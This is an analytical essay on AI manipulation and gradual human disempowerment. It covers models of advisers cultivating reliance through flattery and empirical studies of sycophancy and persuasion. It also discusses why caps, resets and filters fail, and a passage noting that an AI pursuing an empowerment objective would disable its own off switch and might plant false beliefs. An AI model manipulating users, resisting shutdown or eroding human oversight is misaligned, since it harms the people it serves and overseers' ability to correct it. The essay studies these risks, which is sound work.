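A single message can't show whether an adviser has an incentive to manipulate its user. That depends on how developers train the system. Carroll and colleagues look for this incentive in a diagram of causes and effects. If a path leads from the system's messages through the user's mood to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change that mood. Developers can look for such a path before the system has sent anything. A longer planning horizon gives the system more opportunities to manipulate. For example, a recommender can't addict a user in one step but may do so over many.

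Establishing intent requires comparing policies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a test by Ward and colleagues. Suppose an adviser flatters its users and they keep coming back. If plain answers would have served its objective equally well if the users had been certain to return, then the adviser flattered them to bring them back. As with a hyperproperty, one history isn't enough to check this.

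Covertness depends on what the user already knows. "Only two rooms left at this price" is covert only if the traveller doesn't recognise the sales technique. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, which can manipulate someone who sees exactly what is going on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This definition covers the guilt trip, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that bypassing reason is too broad a criterion. People usually believe what a friend tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and the friend isn't manipulating them.

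Harm again depends on what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with their earlier selves doesn't show this, because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate these "natural shifts", but for a news feed it is unclear whether to compare against a rival feed, posts in order of date or no feed at all. The harm from each use may also be trivial. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a platform user who loses the time to do the laundry, and eventually loses years to scrolling.

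A single message can contain a recognisable manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used such cues and how much participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. Manipulation can also work through true statements, as when somebody mentions recent plane crashes to keep a friend off a flight.

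### A model of growing reliance

Some researchers have proposed making a powerful AI safe by "boxing" it, which means letting it only answer questions, since people are free to ignore the answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether boxing still works if people come to rely on the answers. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

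Let x_t be the state of the world in round t, m_t the adviser's message and ε_t the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The model has two equations:

> x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t)
>
> ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t) (1 − ε_t)

In the first equation, the person follows the advice with probability ε_t and otherwise acts as she would have without it. T₀ gives the probability of each next state if she acts on her own, and D gives it if she follows the advice. In the second equation, η(m_t) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε_t slows the growth of ε_t as it approaches 1.

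Suppose ε starts at 0, every message has η = 0.1 and reliance never fades. Each message then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance. After one message ε is 0.1, after ten it is about 0.65, and after sixteen about 0.81. If δ were 0.05, ε would level off at two thirds, where growth and decay balance.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can secure whatever the adviser sends. Her guaranteed value is

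> W(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V^{π,σ}(x, ε),

where π is her own policy, σ is the adviser's policy for choosing messages, and V is the resulting value by her own aims, with later rounds counting for less. She picks the best policy she can, given that the adviser will send the worst possible messages. Her policy covers only what she does when she isn't following the advice, so it can't depend on the messages. The definition also holds ε fixed at its current level.

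Each day, a music student either practises the piano, worth 1 to her, or watches television, worth 0. Without advice, she always practises. An adviser that keeps recommending television persuades her on a fraction ε of days, so her guaranteed value per day is 1 − ε. After the sixteen rounds above, this guaranteed value is 0.19.

Oberman proves that a higher ε never raises the guaranteed value if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. An adviser with more influence can then always imitate one with less by sometimes recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

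Now suppose the adviser always recommends practising. The student practises every day, but her guaranteed value is still 1 − ε, because she couldn't resist if the advice changed. Oberman relates this to the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used.

His disempowerment index gives credit for good advice:

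> Dis_t = V_alone(x₀) − E[V_t].

V_alone(x₀) is the most the person could have achieved from the start without an adviser. E[V_t] is the average value she can still achieve at time t, given how the adviser actually behaves. Both use her original aims. The index has three parts:

> Dis_t = displacement + channel − benevolence.

Displacement is the value she has lost because the world is already in a worse state, for instance because she has sold the piano. The channel term is the further guaranteed value she has lost by relying on the adviser. The benevolence term is how much better the adviser's actual messages are for her than the worst ones it could send. For the adviser that always recommends practising, the benevolence term cancels the channel term and the index is zero. A designer who wanted to forbid disempowerment would therefore have to decide whether losing a guarantee counts as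 harm when nothing bad has resulted.

### When building reliance pays

Suppose the adviser's reward is the approval its user gives each message. The adviser can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can cultivate reliance with a message that is more flattering but slightly less useful. Such a message earns c less approval, but a user who relies on the adviser is less critical, which adds αε to the approval of every message.

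Without decay, a cultivating message sent at ε = 0 costs c now and adds αη to the approval in every later round. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, these gains are worth αηγ/(1 − γ), so cultivating pays if

> γ > c/(αη + c).

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold for γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.45, the best policy always answers. At γ = 0.55, it cultivates for two rounds, which raises ε to 0.19, and then stops because each further message would raise ε by less. At γ = 0.9, it cultivates for 21 rounds and raises ε to 0.89. The adviser's reward for each message is the same in all three cases.

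The number of rounds in a session can have a similar effect. Suppose ε returns to 0 at the end of every session. In Oberman's example, γ is 0.95 and a cultivating message still loses 0.1, but η is 0.01. A cultivating message in the first round therefore adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. In a fifteen-round session, the discounted gain over the fourteen later rounds is 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a sixteen-round session, it is 0.102. The best policy therefore cultivates in a sixteen-round session but never in a fifteen-round one.

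The student would hardly notice the difference. A cultivating message in the second round would again leave only fourteen rounds to benefit from it, which is too few, so the best policy for sixteen rounds sends just one, and ε reaches 0.01. Without resets, the same adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds and raise ε to 0.47. The safe session length also depends heavily on η. With η = 0.1, cultivating is already worthwhile for the adviser in a three-round session.

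### Checks, caps and resets

One way to box an adviser is to check each message and block it if it would move the person too far from what she would otherwise have done. This kind of check can't detect cultivation, because how much a message builds reliance is separate from what it recommends. For example, "You're playing beautifully, so practise today as planned, and ask me again tomorrow" recommends exactly what the student was already going to do, so it passes the check at any threshold, but it may still raise ε. Certifying that ε is low at deployment doesn't help either, because a sufficiently patient adviser has a reason to raise it almost to 1.

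This result doesn't rule out every check on messages. If reliance fades at rate δ, a filter that blocked every message with η above δ/9 would keep ε below 0.1 if it started there. But the filter would have to estimate η from the text, and Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest this would be difficult.

Even a small influence in each round can permit a large total loss. Suppose an adviser changes the probabilities of what happens in each round by at most κ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total value then changes by at most

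> κ/(1 − γ)².

With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 5, out of a maximum total value of 10. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the rounds, and the other from the possibility that a single bad round spoils all the rounds after it.

If the student has a five per cent chance of watching television each day, she loses 0.5 of the 10. Suppose instead that the adviser tells her every day to sell her piano, and each time she has a five per cent chance of doing so. Because she can never get another, she loses about 3.1.

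A cap that held ε at 0.05 would limit the loss of guaranteed value to the same 5, whatever the adviser sent. But after two weeks the student has more likely than not sold her piano, and the cap would not reverse the sale. The bound is also uninformative unless the cap is below 1 − γ. With the 0.05 cap and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 500 when at most 100 can be lost. A looser cap can also leave the adviser with a reason to build reliance up to the limit.

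A reset removes the adviser's reason to cultivate if sessions are short enough. But the adviser may cultivate anyway, perhaps because it learned to flatter from its training data, and a reset doesn't limit how far ε rises within a session. With η = 0.1, ε could reach 0.79 by the last round of a sixteen-round session. A reset also doesn't reverse losses that have already happened, such as the loss of the piano.

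Real resets are probably weaker than the model's. In the model, a reset lowers the person's reliance, whereas a real operator can clear only the assistant's memory. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned each participant to no assistant or to one that was sycophantic (affirming the participant's views), neutral or challenging. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it twelve times. The assistants kept no memory between conversations, yet participants with the sycophantic or neutral one felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks passed.

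Participants with the sycophantic assistant preferred the advice of friends and family to the assistant's less strongly than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70, but did not spend significantly less time with other people. The change in preference appeared early and persisted, which doesn't look like steady growth in reliance, although fast growth that soon levelled off would produce much the same pattern.

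In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their reported uptake of the advice rose slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. The rise was not significantly faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions every day.

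### Reliance that starts high

In Oberman's equation, reliance can grow whether or not the advice is good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an adviser's accuracy affects reliance. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

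In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95 per cent of those with the always-right adviser accepted its answer, compared with 61 per cent of those with the always-wrong adviser. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90 and 89 per cent. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

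A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. When students received no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 48 per cent of them to abandon the correct answer, and one that had been right four times persuaded 38 per cent. The difference was not significant.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. If so, ε may start well above 0. The adviser then has less to gain from cultivating reliance, but only because the person's guaranteed value is already low. The results also suggest telling people promptly when the advice was wrong, a safeguard that the model leaves out. Oberman deliberately omits the quality of advice because he wants a guarantee that holds however good or bad the advice is.

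These percentages don't measure ε directly. In the third experiment, conversations changed 42 per cent of answers while a bare hint changed 17 per cent, so students were responding to arguments as well as to a source they trusted. The experiments also consisted of five short conversations, so they provide little evidence about habits that form over months.

### Turning the index into a test

The disempowerment index has a short formula, so a test based on it looks short too:

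```
event DISEMPOWERED(history):
    before = best_value_alone(first_state, abilities, aims)
    now = value_with_adviser(current_state, reliance,
                             abilities, aims)
    return yes if before - now is above 2
```

Most of the program's length comes from specifying its inputs, which are the person's abilities and aims before the adviser arrived and a model of how her life would go without the adviser. If the history begins with several months in which she acts alone, a short program might estimate her abilities from them, much as it could train a classifier on labelled photographs. Her aims are harder to infer, because a student who skips practice may be tired rather than uninterested. If the history begins with the adviser's first message, the program has no earlier behavior from which to estimate either.

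Reliance is also hard to measure. A navigation app can easily count how often a driver takes the recommended turn, but that count includes turns she would have taken anyway. Suppose the app recommends what she would have done anyway at 80 per cent of junctions. She then takes 80 per cent of the recommended turns if ε is 0, and 90 per cent if ε is 0.5. Measuring her reliance requires knowing what she would have done at the other junctions without the app.

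If designers did find a short test for reliance, they could use a series of thresholds to cover its gradual growth. But a human teacher whose student came to depend on him could still set the precedent for crossing each threshold.

### When the person's aims change

Oberman's model leaves out several other things. It treats reliance as a single number, although people may trust an assistant with directions but not with money. In the model, a person either follows advice or ignores it, whereas a real driver might infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also keeps the person's own abilities constant, but resetting ε to 0 won't restore the skill of someone who has forgotten how to find their way.

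The most serious omission is the possibility that the music student's aims change. If the adviser's messages gradually make her prefer television, she will watch it even on days when she ignores the advice, so ε could be 0. She has then lost a great deal by her original aims but nothing by her new ones. Always judging her by her original aims would also count a good education as a loss if it changed what she cared about. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want to be influenced, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. But users may approve because their aims have changed.

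In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The trial varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet over the month, participants using the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and more interest in future AI companionship. They seem to have come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. A cap on ε wouldn't prevent this, because it limits how often people follow advice and not what they want.

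## Gradual disempowerment tested against the proofs

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of the kind of influence people get from a vote, a wage and the right to strike. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot still has that influence. People can lose it without being manipulated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves slowly, no AI system tries to seize power and each one does what its owner asks.

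### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the institutions need them. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. In the US, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to educate taxpayers, and human police officers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people underestimate it because nobody has seen a society without it.

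"Gradual Disempowerment" draws its best evidence from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Even these states need human soldiers and officials, so they are evidence only of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens for taxes. Pensioners are a weak counterexample. Many countries look after them although the economy needs little of their labour, but pensioners also vote and have relatives who work, so their case is little guide to how a whole population that nobody needs would be treated.

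AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex work, but AI may be able to do the complex work too. A firm that requires human approval for each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Markets and governments also reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

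Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments but decide less and less. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Owning capital may not be enough protection, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out far richer.

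The argument about culture is similar. A very destructive ideology used to die out along with the communities it ruined, because it needed living followers. If AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, an ideology may no longer need human followers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce the same personality in other companies' models. Sydney spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, though it did little harm.

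A healthy state that tries to repair a failing economy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If it taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they now depend on the state's payments, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The same incentives to replace people apply to firms, ministries and broadcasters, so all of these institutions may weaken together.

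The last step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people could lose their influence permanently, and might even die out. Regimes that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed because they relied on people to run them. A state with automated administration, police and armed forces might not collapse. The paper makes a good case that institutions would drift in this direction, but its case that the loss would be permanent is weaker, because it requires every major country to automate the institutions that people could otherwise use to reverse the process.

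### Resistance and warnings

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that pushes towards disaster, when societies also resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. AI has already provoked strikes by screenwriters, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. The people it displaces may be skilled professionals who organise better than the Luddites could. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the US does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single slide into global disempowerment is unlikely.

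He is probably right that the process would not be smooth. But he concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a country that holds back may become weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and argue that an AI-run security service could predict and stop it. Much may depend on timing, because a strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. People therefore have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, which is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

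Well-aligned AI might warn people in time, but they may not act on the warning. Suppose a chief executive asks her assistant whether to let AI make all purchasing decisions, and it answers that people will lose control of the economy if every firm does this. She may believe it and go ahead anyway, because her competitors will. AI that helps firms and governments reach binding agreements would be more useful than a warning. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. If these arrive early enough, the argument for gradual disempowerment could fail.

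They would also have to want people to stay in charge, which doesn't follow from wanting them to be well. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent with a fixed goal of human welfare has no reason to get rid of people, but may have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it, since this need not harm anyone. The argument does not apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal or expects human corrections to improve its work.

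### Ten thousand agents and their managers

Suppose 10,000 employers each use a separate Golden Handcuffs agent to schedule work and decide which tasks to automate. A manager at each firm serves as the agent's mentor. Over ten years, these firms together push wages from 60 per cent of national income to below 50 per cent. Each firm accounts for about a thousandth of a percentage point of the fall.

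The table tests a crude version of disempowerment and a fuller one against the conditions of Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee.

| Condition | Wages fall below half of national income | No human institution has reversed an AI decision in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Testable on one agent's record | with a feed of national statistics | with records from courts, elections and companies |
| Short to describe | yes | probably not |
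| Unprecedented | yes | yes |
| Never caused by a mentor | no | no |
| Caused by a single agent | no | no |

An agent at a bakery sees shifts and flour orders, not national income, but its designers can add a feed of official statistics. When the statistics office publishes a figure below 50 per cent, the event appears in all 10,000 records at once. Golden Handcuffs agents also yield after unprecedented events they did not cause, so every agent hands control to its manager before its next action.

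Once the wage share first falls below 50 per cent, "the wage share has been below 50 per cent at some time" is true at every later step. So with a margin of ten bits, no agent can take any of the next 37 actions, which is a day and a half of hourly decisions. The managers could use this pause to reverse course together. But each of them has the same reasons to automate as the week before, and after the 37 actions the corollary no longer prevents the agents from acting.

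Before the figure appears, the guarantee restrains nobody, because no single agent's action triggers the event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control in general as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Adding a ladder of thresholds helps little. To catch one firm's contribution, the thresholds would have to be a thousandth of a point apart. Numbering 100,000 of them takes 17 bits instead of the 7 needed for 99, so L has to be 1,024 times larger. The published share also moves by more than a thousandth of a point for unrelated reasons, and those movements would usually push it across a threshold before any one agent's action did.

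Designers could try an event inside the firm, such as "the agent now makes a decision that a person here used to make". The agent's own record can show this, and a single action can trigger it. But the manager triggers it on the first day by handing over the shift rota. Blocking every later handover would also defeat the purpose of buying the agent.

The scenario conflicts most directly with the proofs over whether mentors can be trusted not to cause a catastrophe. Trusting them is easier if a catastrophe would take a complicated failure, but gradual disempowerment requires nothing complicated from any one person. Each manager makes an ordinary business decision, often a good one for the firm, and together these decisions produce an outcome that none of the managers would choose.

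Competition also threatens the guarantee. If the agent makes one decision an hour, its scheduled handovers keep a mentor in control most of the time for decades. While firms accept this, the agents slow disempowerment by keeping managers at work. But a rival firm can buy an agent without scheduled handovers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms that give up control, and these handovers are a very strict form of oversight.

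### If the description were free

Suppose the programming language had a single short instruction that correctly detects disempowerment. K(E) would then be tiny, and every agent's limit would cover the event. The instruction would improve the timing of a pause, but the 10,000 firms would still reach disempowerment, because no agent would take the decisive step alone and the managers would keep delegating.

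If one agent instead ran all 10,000 firms and saw all their payrolls, its own action could push the wage share past a threshold. The guarantee would then work as long as the managers refused to cross the thresholds themselves. But one agent controlling so much of the economy would itself be dangerous.

If a single agent would cause the harm and mentors reliably refused to cause it, whether the proofs ruled it out would depend on how simply it could be described. Neither condition holds in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, so a shorter description would not be enough for the proofs to rule it out.

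A good measure of disempowerment would still be useful, because mentors need to know what to refuse and governments need to know when to intervene. Crude measures can mislead them. For example, if a law made firms employ people in jobs with no real decisions, the wage share would stay high while human influence disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can understand it. They do not say what levels would be dangerous.

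### Putting a number on human power

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, so measuring how much power AI holds is not enough to detect every loss of control. Control also depends on who has it and at what level. For example, a government may keep control of the food supply while farmers lose control of their farms.

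Several formulas quantify this idea. Suppose an engineer can send a day's spare water to any one of four districts. The utility then lets an AI system decide about two of them, so she can choose only between the other two.

Information-theoretic empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that result:

> max_π I(a; s′)

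Here π gives the probability of each action a, s′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between a and s′, the number of bits that knowing one tells you about the other. If the engineer's choices work reliably, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with four districts and 1 bit with two.

Turner's POWER measures how well an agent in a given state could do across many possible aims, by averaging the best attainable reward over a probability distribution of reward functions. If each district's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and the chosen outcome then lasts, POWER is the expected value of the largest of k such numbers, k/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues designed POWER to study what AI agents would seek. As Clark recounts, they proved in 2021 that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

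Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals that a person can actually attain. For each goal g, let C_g be the chance that she reaches it if she tries, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is

> I_h = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is a number above 1. They suggest ζ = 2, which rewards reliability. Four goals that she can each reach half the time then give 0 bits, while two certain goals give 1 bit.

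The table shows the engineer's results, ignoring the discount for delay. In the last row, she picks the wrong valve one time in ten.

| Measure | Four districts | Two districts | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | a world-model and her possible actions |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.67 | a world-model, a distribution of reward functions and a discount rate |
| Heitzig and Potham, no mistakes | 2 bits | 1 bit | a world-model, a model of her behaviour, her possible goals, ζ and a discount rate |
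| Heitzig and Potham, 10 per cent mistakes | 1.70 bits | 0.70 bits | the same |

Empowerment and POWER don't account for a person's mistakes, because both are calculated as if she uses her options as well as possible. This matters when an AI system offers people more choices than they can handle. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a very long list of options can reduce a person's power.

The measure depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the list includes goals such as "water goes to the north or the east", so that any non-empty set of districts counts as a goal. The engineer can attain all 15 such goals at first, and 12 of them after losing two districts, so her power falls from 3.91 bits to 3.58. She has lost the same choices as before, but the measured loss is a third of a bit instead of a whole bit. A safety test with a threshold of half a bit would detect the loss with the original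 list but not with this one.

C_g also depends on what the AI system will do, because the system may help or hinder a person in reaching a goal. A test based on C_g would therefore have to predict the agent's own policy. No program can compute the Golden Handcuffs agent's policy, so a test for that agent would have to use a simpler policy in its place.

### Adding up across people

Disempowerment of a society requires a total, and empowerment and POWER don't provide one. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers as follows:

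> P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

with the sum over people and a positive number ξ that sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. They derive this form from a set of axioms, including that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the order between them does not reverse.

With ξ = 1, two engineers with 2 bits each have P = 1. If one rises to 3 bits and the other falls to 1, their total is still 4 bits, but P falls to 0.68. An assistant designed only to raise its user's power would make that trade whenever it could. Such a trade is possible when power comes from a fixed stock, such as water or money, so that one person can gain only if another loses. Heitzig and Potham's AI system would usually split such a stock equally.

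That is a result about a formula. Heitzig and Potham do not report an experiment in which helping one person weakened another, and they leave how people affect each other's power for later work. But the trade-offs mean somebody has to choose ξ. If ξ is 1 and one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, no gain by one other person who started with 1 bit can make up for it. If ξ is 10, even the combined gains of 1,023 such people cannot. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it as a way to protect minimal individual rights.

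The total also depends on which people are included. If a town grows from 10,000 people to 20,000 and everyone has the same power as before, P falls by exactly one bit, and a threshold on P would treat the growth as disempowerment. If the sum covered only the living, a death would raise P, however powerful the person had been. Heitzig and Potham define P for a given set of people, and expect such problems when AI systems use it on a large scale.

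Their long-term measure, L(s), extends P over the possible futures:

> L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ],

where the sum runs over times u from t onwards. The discount γ_r sets how much later times count, η sets how much the measure penalises periods of low power, and ρ how much it penalises uncertainty. (This L has nothing to do with the Golden Handcuffs parameter.) With η = ρ = 1, a one per cent chance that P drops by ten bits for good lowers L(s) by about 3.5 bits. It can therefore register a danger long before people lose anything, as a look-ahead event does.

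So disempowerment has a short formula, in the sense that all of these equations fit on a page. The program that applies them has to be much longer, because it must include a model of how society works, a model of how people behave given their goals, and a list of the goals they might have. It might learn some of this from the agent's record, which would shorten the test, but the record would have to cover much more than one firm. The program would also take a very long time to run, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large world-models to a follow-up paper. The six or so numerical settings add few bits, but they can determine whether a given change counts as a catastrophe.

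Heitzig and Potham intend the formula as an objective for an AI system to pursue, in moderation, rather than as a test for a forbidden event. They also consider forbidding any action that lowers L(s), but warn that every available action might lower it. An AI system that pursued L(s) would often ask people to confirm irreversible orders and would usually let them pause it. But in most versions of a simple model, it would disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. Anyone who wants the measure to protect people's right to switch the system off, or their right not to be deceived, would have to add these to it.

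### Disempowerment in recorded conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Who's in Charge?" calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose someone who cares about a local forest asks an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, her action conflicts with her values, even though she understands the situation and still cares about the forest.

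A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will disempower the user. One language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, it rated a conversation severe for reality distortion if the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot, and severe for value judgment if the user systematically left moral questions to the assistant.

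Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

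The study also found signs that some of this harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. One of them said "it wasn't me". Some of the assistant's romantic scripts included manipulation tactics, which may have given users influence in ways that harmed the recipients, whom the study could not observe.

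Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Such conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

These rates could be too high or too low. The filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, false alarms would outnumber the severe cases of reality distortion that the study reports.

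Single transcripts also leave out most of what happens to a person. Someone who follows bad advice may never return to say so, and people who have fully accepted a false belief don't see anything to regret. For privacy reasons, the study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it can't show reliance building up over months. It also doesn't show what people would have believed or done without the assistant, since they might have got the same advice from a friend.

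Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment deliberately excludes the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. Their example of an excluded loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By Oberman's measure of guaranteed value, however, a driver who can't find the way without an app has lost something even if the app always works.

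Sharma and colleagues suggest one way harm to individuals could lead to gradual disempowerment. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win and their work reflects the assistants' values more than their human members', more and more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

But the economic argument doesn't depend on anyone being disempowered in a conversation. Software development accounts for about 40 per cent of the conversations in the study and has one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. A programmer whose assistant writes the code she wanted has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values, but her employer may still need fewer programmers next year.

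## Whether a short set of rules can rule out catastrophe

Nobody has a good test for gradual disempowerment, but designers might not need one. If every catastrophe has to involve something much easier to recognise, such as people dying or going without water, a few rules against those things would be enough. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, built a research programme on a similar hope. Marklund and colleagues seem to have proved the opposite, that a short statement of what people want cannot keep a very capable agent safe. Both positions depend heavily on how reliably an agent can reach some safe outcome.

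### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

"Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis comes from davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), and it applies to AI systems that plan with an explicit world-model. It holds that there is a set of features with these properties:

- people can understand the features;
- each feature gives every finite trajectory in the world-model a score of 0 or less;
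- if all the scores are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly likely;
- with technology that science can already reach, it is feasible to keep all the scores at 0 with high probability.

A trajectory is a course of events that extends from the past into the future. Existential safety means roughly that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its prospects. For the water agent, one feature could be minus the number of people without drinking water on the worst day of the year. It would be 0 if everyone had water that day and −2,000 if a district of 2,000 people had none.

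The last two conditions are hard to meet together. A rule that nobody may ever come to harm would be safe, but no one could satisfy it. A rule that the bypass valve stays shut is easy to satisfy but prevents very little. The hypothesis is that some property Q lies between these extremes:

> everything people would endorse on full reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ nobody kills everyone

Q would limit the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

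Davidad points out that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A test for good music would be very long, but a test for loudness only compares the sound level with a limit. By analogy, Q could be short even if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks.

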